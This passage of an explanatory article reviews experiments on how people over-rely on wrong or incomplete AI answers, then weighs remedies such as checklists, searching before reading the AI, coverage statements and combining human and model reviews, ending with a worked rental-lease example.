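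Participants most often said they decided based on whether sources agreed, and Yazan and colleagues think many accepted a single page that agreed with the chatbot. They also cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues (2024), where searching online about false or misleading news articles made people 18 to 22 percent more likely to rate the articles as true. More checking does not always help if the same error is widespread online.

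Only about 1 percent of the ordinary websites people opened came from links in the chatbot's answers. Links can still affect readers who never open them. Aral and colleagues cite a large experiment in which adding references to AI search results made people trust the results more, even when the references were wrong or invented.

### Choosing a car with AI or a search engine

To see whether AI changes how much people look up, researchers need a comparison group without it. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 experiment in which 90 people chose between pairs of cars for a delivery business. The better car had more cargo space for its length. Some people used an ordinary search engine, and others used a tool based on GPT-3.5 that answered in text without links.

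Each person made five choices. In the last one, the AI tool tended to get one car's cargo space wrong, because it gave the figure with the back seats up instead of folded down.

| | Search engine | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Queries per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Right choices, first four pairs | 92% | 95% |
| Right choices, last pair | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the search experience, out of 5 | 3.1 | 4.4 |

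People with the AI tool worked twice as fast as those without it and chose about as well on the first four pairs of cars. On the last pair, their accuracy matched the tool's. Of the 51 people with the tool, 27 received a wrong answer, and all 27 chose the wrong car. None of the 27 rephrased the question and asked again. The 11 people who broke the question into four or more queries all received correct figures and chose correctly, so how people asked mattered more than any checking they did afterward. People with and without the tool rated their results as almost equally reliable.

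How much such a tool helps or hurts depends on how often it misleads people. If the three-point advantage on the first four pairs were real, the AI tool would lower overall accuracy once more than about 6 percent of choices were like the last one. But the advantage could easily be due to chance, and without it even rare errors would leave people slightly less accurate, though much faster. Current models make far fewer mistakes of this kind than GPT-3.5 did, but how people respond to a mistake may have changed less.

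Yazan and colleagues describe a similar result from a 2024 experiment on medical questions by Sunnie Kim, Vera Liao and three others. Participants could consult other sources, but those given a chatbot did so less than those without AI and gave fewer right answers. Chatbot users who searched the web agreed with the chatbot less blindly and were more accurate. The study relied on people's own reports of whether they had used another source, which are less dependable than a browser log.

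### Newer experiments with false answers

In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people answered questions about videos, so they could check the AI assistant by watching the relevant part. A truthful assistant made people who had not watched that part much more accurate. In the last round of one condition, the researchers replaced it with an assistant that gave false answers, without telling participants. Accuracy among people who had not watched the relevant part fell to about 20 percent. They gave 45 percent of the answers about short videos and 60 percent of the answers about long ones. AI help barely changed how confident people felt.

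*Can You Tell Me?* (2026) compared ordinary search results, an AI Overview and a chat assistant on yes-or-no health questions. People gave fewer right answers when the overview was wrong. They opened few pages, probably because the short extracts under the links often contained enough information to answer yes or no.

AI advice may also make people less willing to admit that they don't know something. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people could decline to answer any question. Those who could consult an AI model declined less often, even when its advice was wrong and accurate answers were rewarded. Someone who admitted they didn't know would have a reason to keep looking after an incomplete answer.

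### Color-coded warnings

In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tested whether warnings would make people check. They used GPT-3, an even older model, because it provided a probability for each piece of text it produced. When a measurement in an answer had a probability of 50 percent or less, the tool highlighted it in red. One group saw only these red highlights, another also saw green highlights on the more probable measurements, and the last group saw plain text. The 120 participants each made three choices, and the tool's first answer was again often wrong for the third choice.

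On that choice, 26 percent of people who saw plain text were right, compared with 53 percent of those who saw red highlights and 58 percent of those who saw both colors. Most of the improvement came from people who saw a red number and asked again.

The warnings also led people to check more often when the tool was wrong. Among people whose first query asked for a full comparison of the two cars, 15 of the 31 who saw colors asked a meaningful follow-up question when the tool was wrong, compared with 5 of 24 when it was right. With plain text, only 2 of 19 did so on either choice. People in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues had no such warnings, and checked wrong answers no more often than right ones.

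This test favored warnings because the researchers made sure that the model assigned low probability to the wrong numbers, and they gave it the correct measurements for every later query. Anyone who heeded a red number and asked again could therefore get the right figures. In ordinary use, a model can assign high probability to a wrong answer, and asking again may produce the same mistake.

A colored highlight also can't mark something the answer leaves out, such as a side effect. A tool could warn users that something is missing, but *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that clinicians missed more conditions when an AI model withheld its inaccurate predictions and told them it was deferring to them.

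### When fewer sources do no harm

In a 2025 experiment by Kaiser and colleagues, which Yazan and colleagues describe, people used either Google or ChatGPT to pick the best of several options. The ChatGPT users visited fewer outside websites, but their choices were no worse.

Liang and colleagues (2025) had people use both Bing's search engine and its chatbot across 24 tasks. People performed equally well with either, but with the chatbot they clicked less, finished sooner and felt more successful. Citing what appears to be the same experiment, Khodakov reports in *Comparing User Behavior in Information Retrieval Using Traditional Search Engines and LLMs* that in 53 percent of chatbot searches people looked at no source except the answer itself.

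Khodakov also ran an experiment with people from two Dutch universities, who used either the search engine DuckDuckGo or Grok 4.3, a much newer model than those in most of these studies. They had to trace a former student's thesis and identify what was wrong with apples in photographs. The Grok users were faster, entered fewer queries and visited fewer websites, but their accuracy was not significantly different. Both groups got so few answers right, however, that the tasks could hardly have revealed a difference. Grok users were also more satisfied overall, except among people who habitually search at length before they decide. Those people may value comparing the alternatives themselves.

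Equal average accuracy can hide worse performance on the cases where the AI fails, as it can in radiology. In a study by Si and colleagues (2024) that Yazan and colleagues cite, people checked factual claims with help from either ChatGPT or Wikipedia passages. They were faster with ChatGPT and about equally accurate overall, but did worse when its explanation was wrong. The results of such experiments therefore depend heavily on how good the AI's answers to the chosen questions are.

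### What false answers can tell us about incomplete ones

The experiments by Kaiser, Liang and Khodakov had no planted errors. The other experiments so far used false statements, such as a wrong animal or measurement, so they provide only indirect evidence about omissions.

Of the findings on wrong answers, those about whether people check probably apply best to incomplete answers, because people decide whether to check before they know what, if anything, is wrong. If they check right and wrong answers equally often, there is little reason to expect them to check incomplete ones more. A missing fact gives them even less to be suspicious of than a false one, although the physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment overlooked both kinds of error at similar rates.

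When people do check, the result is likely to differ between wrong and incomplete answers. If a chatbot answers "elephants" and the reader finds "dolphins" on a website, the reader can see the conflict and has to choose. An incomplete answer may not conflict with anything the reader finds. If a second page repeats most of the same facts and adds none, a reader who judges answers by whether sources agree, as most of Yazan's participants did, will conclude that the answer is sound and stop checking.

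A second page that supplies a fact missing from the AI answer may be harder to find than one that corrects a false statement. But if readers do find it, they should accept the missing fact more easily than a correction, because it doesn't contradict the AI answer and they don't have to decide which source to believe. The people who read the missing arguments in Gehlbach and colleagues' experiment used them readily.

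The harm from an incomplete answer is also harder to score. Someone who follows a false answer to a multiple-choice question gets it wrong, but an incomplete answer may still lead them to a better decision than they would have made alone.

### A chatbot that answers only what people ask

Some AI answers are incomplete because of how the question was worded. A person who asks "why are naps bad for you?" may get an accurate list of drawbacks and nothing about the benefits. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, studied this problem in 21 experiments, using Google, ChatGPT, Microsoft's AI-powered Bing and search tools they built. People's existing beliefs shaped their search terms, and the tools returned results that closely matched those terms, so people saw little that might have changed their minds.

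One of these experiments comes close to testing a true but incomplete answer. PsyPost's *Scientists show how you're unknowingly sealing yourself in an information bubble* describes two chatbots that researchers built on the same ChatGPT model. One kept to what the user had asked, while the other gave a broader answer with pros and cons. People who got the broader answers changed their beliefs more, but both groups found their answers equally useful and relevant.

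The equal ratings suggest that people who got the narrow answers didn't feel anything was missing. The same thing happened when people read only one side's arguments about merging two schools, and when Google users had no AI Overview. A company that judged its chatbot only by user ratings would have no reason to prefer the more complete version.

The experiment measured changes in belief, not whether people made better decisions. Moving toward the middle is an improvement only if the evidence is mixed. Comparing the two chatbots also can't measure displacement. A narrow answer to a narrow question is arguably what the user requested, whereas the contract owner asked for every problem and got six.

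Adding a missing point to an answer may not be enough if the answer mentions it only briefly. Tulane University, where Leung works, reports that ordinary ChatGPT answers often mentioned opposing views briefly, but users' beliefs still grew stronger in the direction their question had leaned. In two of the experiments, Leung and Urminsky prompted users to make up for their narrow searches themselves, but this had limited effect.

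Chatbots may encourage narrow questions. In *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), people learned about nutrition with either ChatGPT or Google, then wrote about how they had searched. ChatGPT users described starting with a narrow or specific query in 32 of 98 entries, compared with 5 of 140 for Google users. They also did less to verify information and to tell better sources from worse ones. A specific question often gets a more useful answer, such as a meal plan that suits one person's habits, but it may make the chatbot less likely to raise anything else.

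Readers can't allow for what a summary leaves out if they don't realize they are reading one. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), researchers showed roughly 2,000 people search pages with an AI summary that stressed benefits, one that stressed harms, or no summary. About a fifth were wrong or unsure about whether their page had an AI summary. The summaries influenced people's attitudes, but a summary can do that by exaggerating as well as by omitting, so this is weaker evidence about omissions than the chatbot experiment.

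### The same facts as links or as a summary

An AI answer could also make people learn less from what it does contain. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments that tested this, in which 10,462 participants learned about a topic and then wrote advice on it.

*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the main experiments. In the first, 1,104 people used either Google or ChatGPT to find out how to plant a vegetable garden, then advised an imaginary friend. Because the two tools could have supplied different facts, in the second experiment the researchers had 1,979 people type a single query and gave everyone the same results, either as a set of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. A third experiment, on healthier living, compared Google's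 ordinary results with its AI Overview.

People who learned from AI summaries spent less time learning and reported learning fewer new things. When they gave advice, they put less thought into it, wrote less, and felt less ownership of it. Their advice was more alike from person to person, and other people were less likely to adopt it. These differences persisted even when the summaries came with live web links.

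The second experiment gave both groups the same facts, so omissions in the summary cannot explain its result. People made less use of facts they were given, much as physicians left out good suggestions from GPT-5.4.

Short advice can still be good, and people may have known more than they wrote. Hedrih notes that participants were paid the same however good their advice was, so someone planting their own garden might take more care. But recipients were less likely to adopt the shorter advice, which suggests that they, at least, found something useful missing.

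Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024), in *Cognitive ease at a cost*, found that students who researched a scientific question with a language model put in less mental effort than those who used a search engine, but explored it in less depth.

Effort could also affect whether people notice omissions. The scientists who judged answers about their own papers already knew what to expect. Someone new to gardening might have to learn that drainage matters by opening four websites and seeing that three discuss it and one does not, which they couldn't do with a single summary that omits drainage. Melumad and Yun did not test whether people who learn from links are better at spotting what a later answer leaves out, but their method could be adapted to do so by removing the same important fact from both the links and the summary.

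## What helps people find what an AI answer left out?

A remedy for incomplete answers has to help people find a larger share of the omitted issues. Reducing displacement is not enough, because displacement also falls if people get worse at searching unaided. Something like this seems to have happened when researchers had radiologists search images systematically, which is the oldest remedy for satisfaction of search. Adamo and colleagues trace the idea to Tuddenham's 1962 article.

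### Checklists for radiologists

Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (2006), in *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?*, had 20 radiologists fill in a printed checklist as they read 57 chest X-rays, once with an added nodule and once without. The nodule did not make them worse at detecting other abnormalities. But their accuracy, measured by the average area under the ROC curve, was only 0.68, compared with 0.75 for readers in an earlier experiment who described their search aloud while reading the same X-rays. Accuracy with the checklist seems to have been low even without the nodule, which left little for the nodule to reduce. The researchers advised against using a checklist to reduce satisfaction-of-search errors.

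The radiologists had to keep looking away from the image to a booklet, which did not always follow the order they preferred. Eighteen of the 20 found it tedious and time-consuming, according to *A checklist*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

The experiment in *The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities* avoided the booklet by having 20 radiologists go through a checklist aloud. The nodule still lowered their reports of other real abnormalities, from 46 to 40 percent, and their false reports from 14 to 10 percent. The drop in real reports was about as large as in the 2015 experiment without a checklist. Readers with the checklist reported more abnormalities to begin with, so it may have helped them find more overall, but the two experiments could differ in other ways. (Adamo and colleagues write that checklists "did affect" these errors.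 A "not" is probably missing, since neither experiment found that a checklist helped.)

Beginners may benefit more from a checklist, because they have no search routine for it to disrupt. Kok, Abed and Robben (2017), in *Does the Use of a Checklist Help Medical Students*, gave 20 students a checklist of anatomy, pitfalls and commonly missed diagnoses, while 20 others worked without one. On X-rays with several abnormalities, students with the checklist found 50.1 percent of them, compared with 41.9 percent for the others. That is about one more abnormality for every four X-rays. The scoring did not subtract points for false alarms, and only two of the 18 X-rays were normal, so it is unclear whether the checklist also led to more false alarms.

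An older study, *Omissions in radiology*, directed readers to regions they had neglected. The share of abnormalities they reported rose from 49.3 to 68.3 percent, but false positives also rose, from 4.6 to 10.6 percent. The usual measure of how well people tell abnormal from normal, d′, works out to about 1.7 both before and after, so the readers had become more willing to report abnormalities without getting better at recognizing them.

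That trade-off can still be worthwhile. Suppose both rates apply to separate areas of an image, and one area in ten is abnormal. Among 1,000 areas, directing the search would add 19 correct reports and 54 false ones. In radiology, those false reports could mean many needless scans, but for someone reading a contract, a false alarm may only mean asking the other side one more question. Directed search also suits the kind of satisfaction of search seen in the later X-ray studies, where people see an abnormality but are reluctant to report it.

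### Searching before reading the AI's list

An AI's list can't narrow people's search if they finish searching before they read it. In memory experiments by Wallner and Bäuml, hints did no measurable harm to people who chose when to see them. But searching first means doing the whole search unaided, so the AI saves little time.

The best recent trial of whether it helps to answer before seeing the AI's analysis did not find that it does. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 physicians diagnose written cases with a chatbot based on GPT-4, now an old model. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their answers. The other group wrote down their answers first and could revise them after seeing the analysis.

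| | Average score | Time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Own answers, before any AI | 75% | not reported |
| AI first | 85% | 10.5 minutes |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% | 11.5 minutes |

The three-point difference between the two AI groups could easily be due to chance. But the group that saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, a statistically significant difference. The scores covered the whole answer, so they don't show which group found more of what the AI had left out.

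The trial was also a flawed test of independent searching, because physicians who went first pasted their answers into the chatbot along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48 percent of the time when the prompt included them, and 3 percent of the time when it did not. Telling the AI to disregard the physician's answers did not always work. People who search first will therefore lose much of the benefit of a second opinion if they share their list before the AI has answered.

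A shopping experiment gives more support to reading the source first. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people Amazon customer reviews and AI summaries of reviews for four products. The summaries influenced people's opinions more when shown before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either order. People rated the reviews as more helpful and often underestimated how much the summaries had swayed them. The experiment measured opinions and willingness to buy, so we can't tell whether people who read the reviews first noticed more facts missing from the summaries.

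Seeing the evidence before the AI's answer may not make people better at checking later. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), 552 adults practiced judging health claims, with some seeing the AI's answer first and others the evidence first. About eight days later, 474 of them judged new claims without AI. The evidence-first group did no better and, if anything, slightly worse (odds ratio 0.79, 95 percent confidence interval 0.62 to 1.00). The AI's answers were always correct during practice, so participants had no gaps in them to find.

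A milder approach is to interrupt people with questions that make them think before they accept an answer. These questions could help people notice omissions by getting them to recall what they expected to see. *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts* (2025) tested prompts that asked 40 university students to pause, assess what they understood and consider other perspectives. The students explored more topics, asked more follow-up questions and reported that the prompts were especially useful for considering perspectives they had overlooked.

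Wider exploration should make people more likely to find an omitted fact, and this is the most encouraging result for a remedy that requires little effort from the user. But the study did not count how many omitted facts students found. None of these experiments compares how many omitted issues people find when they search before seeing a partial list with how many they find when they search after seeing the same list.

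### Saying what the AI did not examine

The color-coded warnings tested by Spatharioti and colleagues can't mark an omission, because missing information "leaves no output span to inspect" (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026, *COVERAGE-TRACE*). For example, if a contract review never mentions renewal, there is no sentence about renewal to color red.

A tool could mark the source instead. Karkehabadi and colleagues swap one fact in a source document for others of the same type, such as a different date. They keep the summary fixed and measure how much the swap changes the probability that a language model assigns to the summary's wording. If the probability hardly changes, the summary probably doesn't depend on that fact and may have left it out. They tested this with four open-weight models on 80 matched pairs of summaries, one containing the fact and one omitting it.

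With a method like this, software could highlight the parts of a contract that an AI review does not reflect, such as the renewal clause. But somebody first has to choose which facts to test, and a highlight can't show whether a fact matters. The measure also depends on how the summary is worded. Karkehabadi and colleagues did not test whether such highlights help readers.

A coverage statement is simpler. The AI system tells the reader what it examined, for example "I read clauses 1 to 20 but not the two schedules." If readers assume a list is complete because a helpful speaker would have mentioned anything else, this statement should correct that assumption and show them where to start looking. It would have helped with the scientific answer in which the system wrote that a paper gave no numerical results, although the table was on a page the system had not used.

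The statement is most reliable when software produces it from a record of what the model opened. It can't reveal an issue that the model overlooked in a clause it did read, and readers might take "clauses 1 to 20 examined" to mean that those clauses are safe. Another reason for caution is the experiment in which clinicians missed more conditions when an AI model indicated that it was deferring.

No 2025 or 2026 experiment seems to have tested whether coverage statements help people find omissions. A related study, *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026), tested a summary of social science search results and recommends checks on coverage. People with the summary clicked and reworded their searches slightly less often. But every summary covered the top five results, so the study could not show whether people look further when they know a summary covers less.

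### Working from an outside list

A reader with a list of what an answer should contain can ask a series of smaller questions instead of "is anything missing?" Fact-by-fact checking helps AI judges for the same reason. Taylor describes a study in which researchers removed a collarbone from chest X-rays, and only about 40 percent of radiologists noticed. When the radiologists had a relevant reason for the examination, such as a search for cancer that had spread, 83 percent noticed.

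In the study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, a checklist helped two scientists notice that an AI answer had left out a whole paper. This is direct evidence about an AI omission, but the study had only ten participants.

*Development and validation of a checklist* has stronger figures on reviewing automated output, in this case radiotherapy plans made by software. Eight physicists found 27 of 40 errors without a checklist and 35 of 40 with one, though part of the gain may have come from practice because they always used the checklist second. In a second test with separate groups, trainees found 21 of 40 errors without the checklist and 21 of 30 with it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

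Adding a checklist after people have seen the AI's output does not always help. In *An evaluation of a checklist in musculoskeletal radiographic image interpretation*, McLaughlin, McFadden and colleagues (2024) had 14 radiographers read five sets of bone X-rays with AI help, then read them again with a checklist as well. Average accuracy fell from 73 to 67 percent because three people did worse and nobody improved. The drop could be due to chance. The researchers also used only cases that the AI had got right, so the checklist had no AI omissions to expose, though it could still make people doubt a correct answer.

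A checklist can also leave things out. In the experiment by Kok and colleagues, seven of the 20 students who used the checklist called it incomplete, and the researchers warn that an entry for "rib fractures" could make people forget other problems with the ribs. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) reports a similar problem when authors had to describe how they had used AI. A structured form led to longer and more complete descriptions, but people seldom added anything outside its categories. They may treat the form's categories as the whole subject, much as students did with the branches of a pruned fault tree.

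The list should come from somewhere other than the AI that wrote the answer, since that AI may leave the same subject out of both the answer and the list. A professional body's guide or a standard contract would do. No recent experiment seems to have tested whether an outside list helps people find what a partial AI answer left out.

### Asking the AI again

The easiest remedy is to reply "what is missing?" This could work if the first answer was deliberately short, because the model may have more to add. But *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* argues that the question gives a model nothing specific to check. It is better to ask the AI to go through the outside list and, for each subject, quote the clause that covers it or state that there isn't one. The reader can then look up each quotation.

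Kwon measured what a second pass adds in code review. In two setups, models reviewed the same code again without losing any planted defect that the first pass had found. The second pass found one more defect in three of 24 runs in one setup and in two runs in the other. All five gains came from the same piece of code, so they are weak evidence that a second pass finds more.

### Combining separate searches

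Asking a different model is more likely to find what an answer left out than asking the same model again, provided that the two models miss different things. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared pairs of AI reviews on material with 150 known errors. Two reviews by the same model together found 64 of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 85.

The two models found 35 of the same errors, so each found 60 on average, or 40 percent. If their misses had been unrelated, they would have found at least 64 percent of the errors together. They found 57 percent, which suggests that they tended to miss some of the same ones. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) gives the same reason for expecting limited gains from combining models. The models it tested for choosing relevant research papers agreed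 with one another far more than their accuracy justified.

Combining a person with a model can work better. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks. People and AI models separately decided which of about 1,130 records might belong in a research review. They should have chosen 316. The table shows the results when the researchers kept every record that either member of a pair had chosen.

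| Pair | Eligible records found | Ineligible records kept |
|---|---|---|
| Single human reviewer and human team | 310 (98.1%) | 337 |
| Single human reviewer and GPT-5.4 | 307 (97.2%) | 341 |
| Human team and GPT-5.4 | 296 (93.7%) | 352 |
| Gemini 3 and GPT-5.4 | 295 (93.4%) | 525 |
| GPT-5.4, run twice | 276 (87.3%) | 272 |

Pairing the single reviewer with GPT-5.4 worked almost as well as pairing them with the human team. Two different models together found 12 fewer eligible records than the reviewer and GPT-5.4, and left people with about 180 more ineligible ones to read. These results depend on people and models working separately. If the reviewer had started from GPT-5.4's choices, they might have found fewer of the records the model missed.

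Reviews of scientific work also suggest that a person notices things that more models would not. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), human reviewers and three AI systems mostly commented on different paragraphs. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) analyzed 271 issues that human reviewers raised and four AI agents all missed. Many concerned what a statistical result meant, whether the conclusions followed from the evidence, or subject knowledge that was not in the code.

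### A worked example with a rental contract

A tenant can combine several of these remedies before signing a lease. They could ask an AI system to review the contract but wait to read its reply. First, they would list eight subjects from a tenants' association guide in a table, look for each one in the contract, and write down the clause number and their own verdict. Then they would read the AI's review and record in the last column what it said about each subject.

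| Subject | What the contract contains | Tenant's verdict | Named by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent increases | Clause 3: any amount, at any time | Problem | Yes |
| Late fees | Clause 4: 10 percent of the rent per day | Problem | Yes |
| Deposit | Clause 5: no deadline for returning it | Problem | Yes |
| Repairs | Clause 8: tenant pays for all of them | Problem | Yes |
| Renewal | Clause 2: another full year unless the tenant objects | Problem | No |
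| Leaving early | No clause | Problem | No |
| Landlord's visits | Clause 9: one day's notice | Fine | No |
| Utilities | Clause 6: tenant also pays for the hallway | Fine | Yes |
| Not on the list | Clause 14: tenant pays the landlord's legal costs | Not checked | Yes |

The tenant and the AI each found six problems, four of them the same, so together they found eight. The tenant reread clause 6 and agreed with the AI. If the tenant had read the AI's review first and stopped there, they would have missed the renewal clause and the lack of any way to leave early. The lack of an early exit is especially easy to miss when reading the contract, because there is no clause to notice.

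The tenants' association list doesn't cover the subject of clause 14. The tenant could have caught this omission without the AI by also reading every clause that didn't match a subject on the list.

The overlap also gives a rough idea of how much both searches missed. The tenant found four of the AI's six problems, or two thirds. If they found two thirds of all the problems, their own six imply a total of nine, so about one is still missing. In general, the estimate is

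total ≈ (found by the tenant × found by the AI) / found by both

The calculation makes sense only if the tenant searched before reading the AI's list. Even then, it tends to underestimate the total, because obvious problems are easy for both to find. For the two models in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, it gives at most 103 errors, when there were 150. The tenant should treat nine as a minimum and, if the lease is expensive to get out of, also ask someone who knows rental law to read it.
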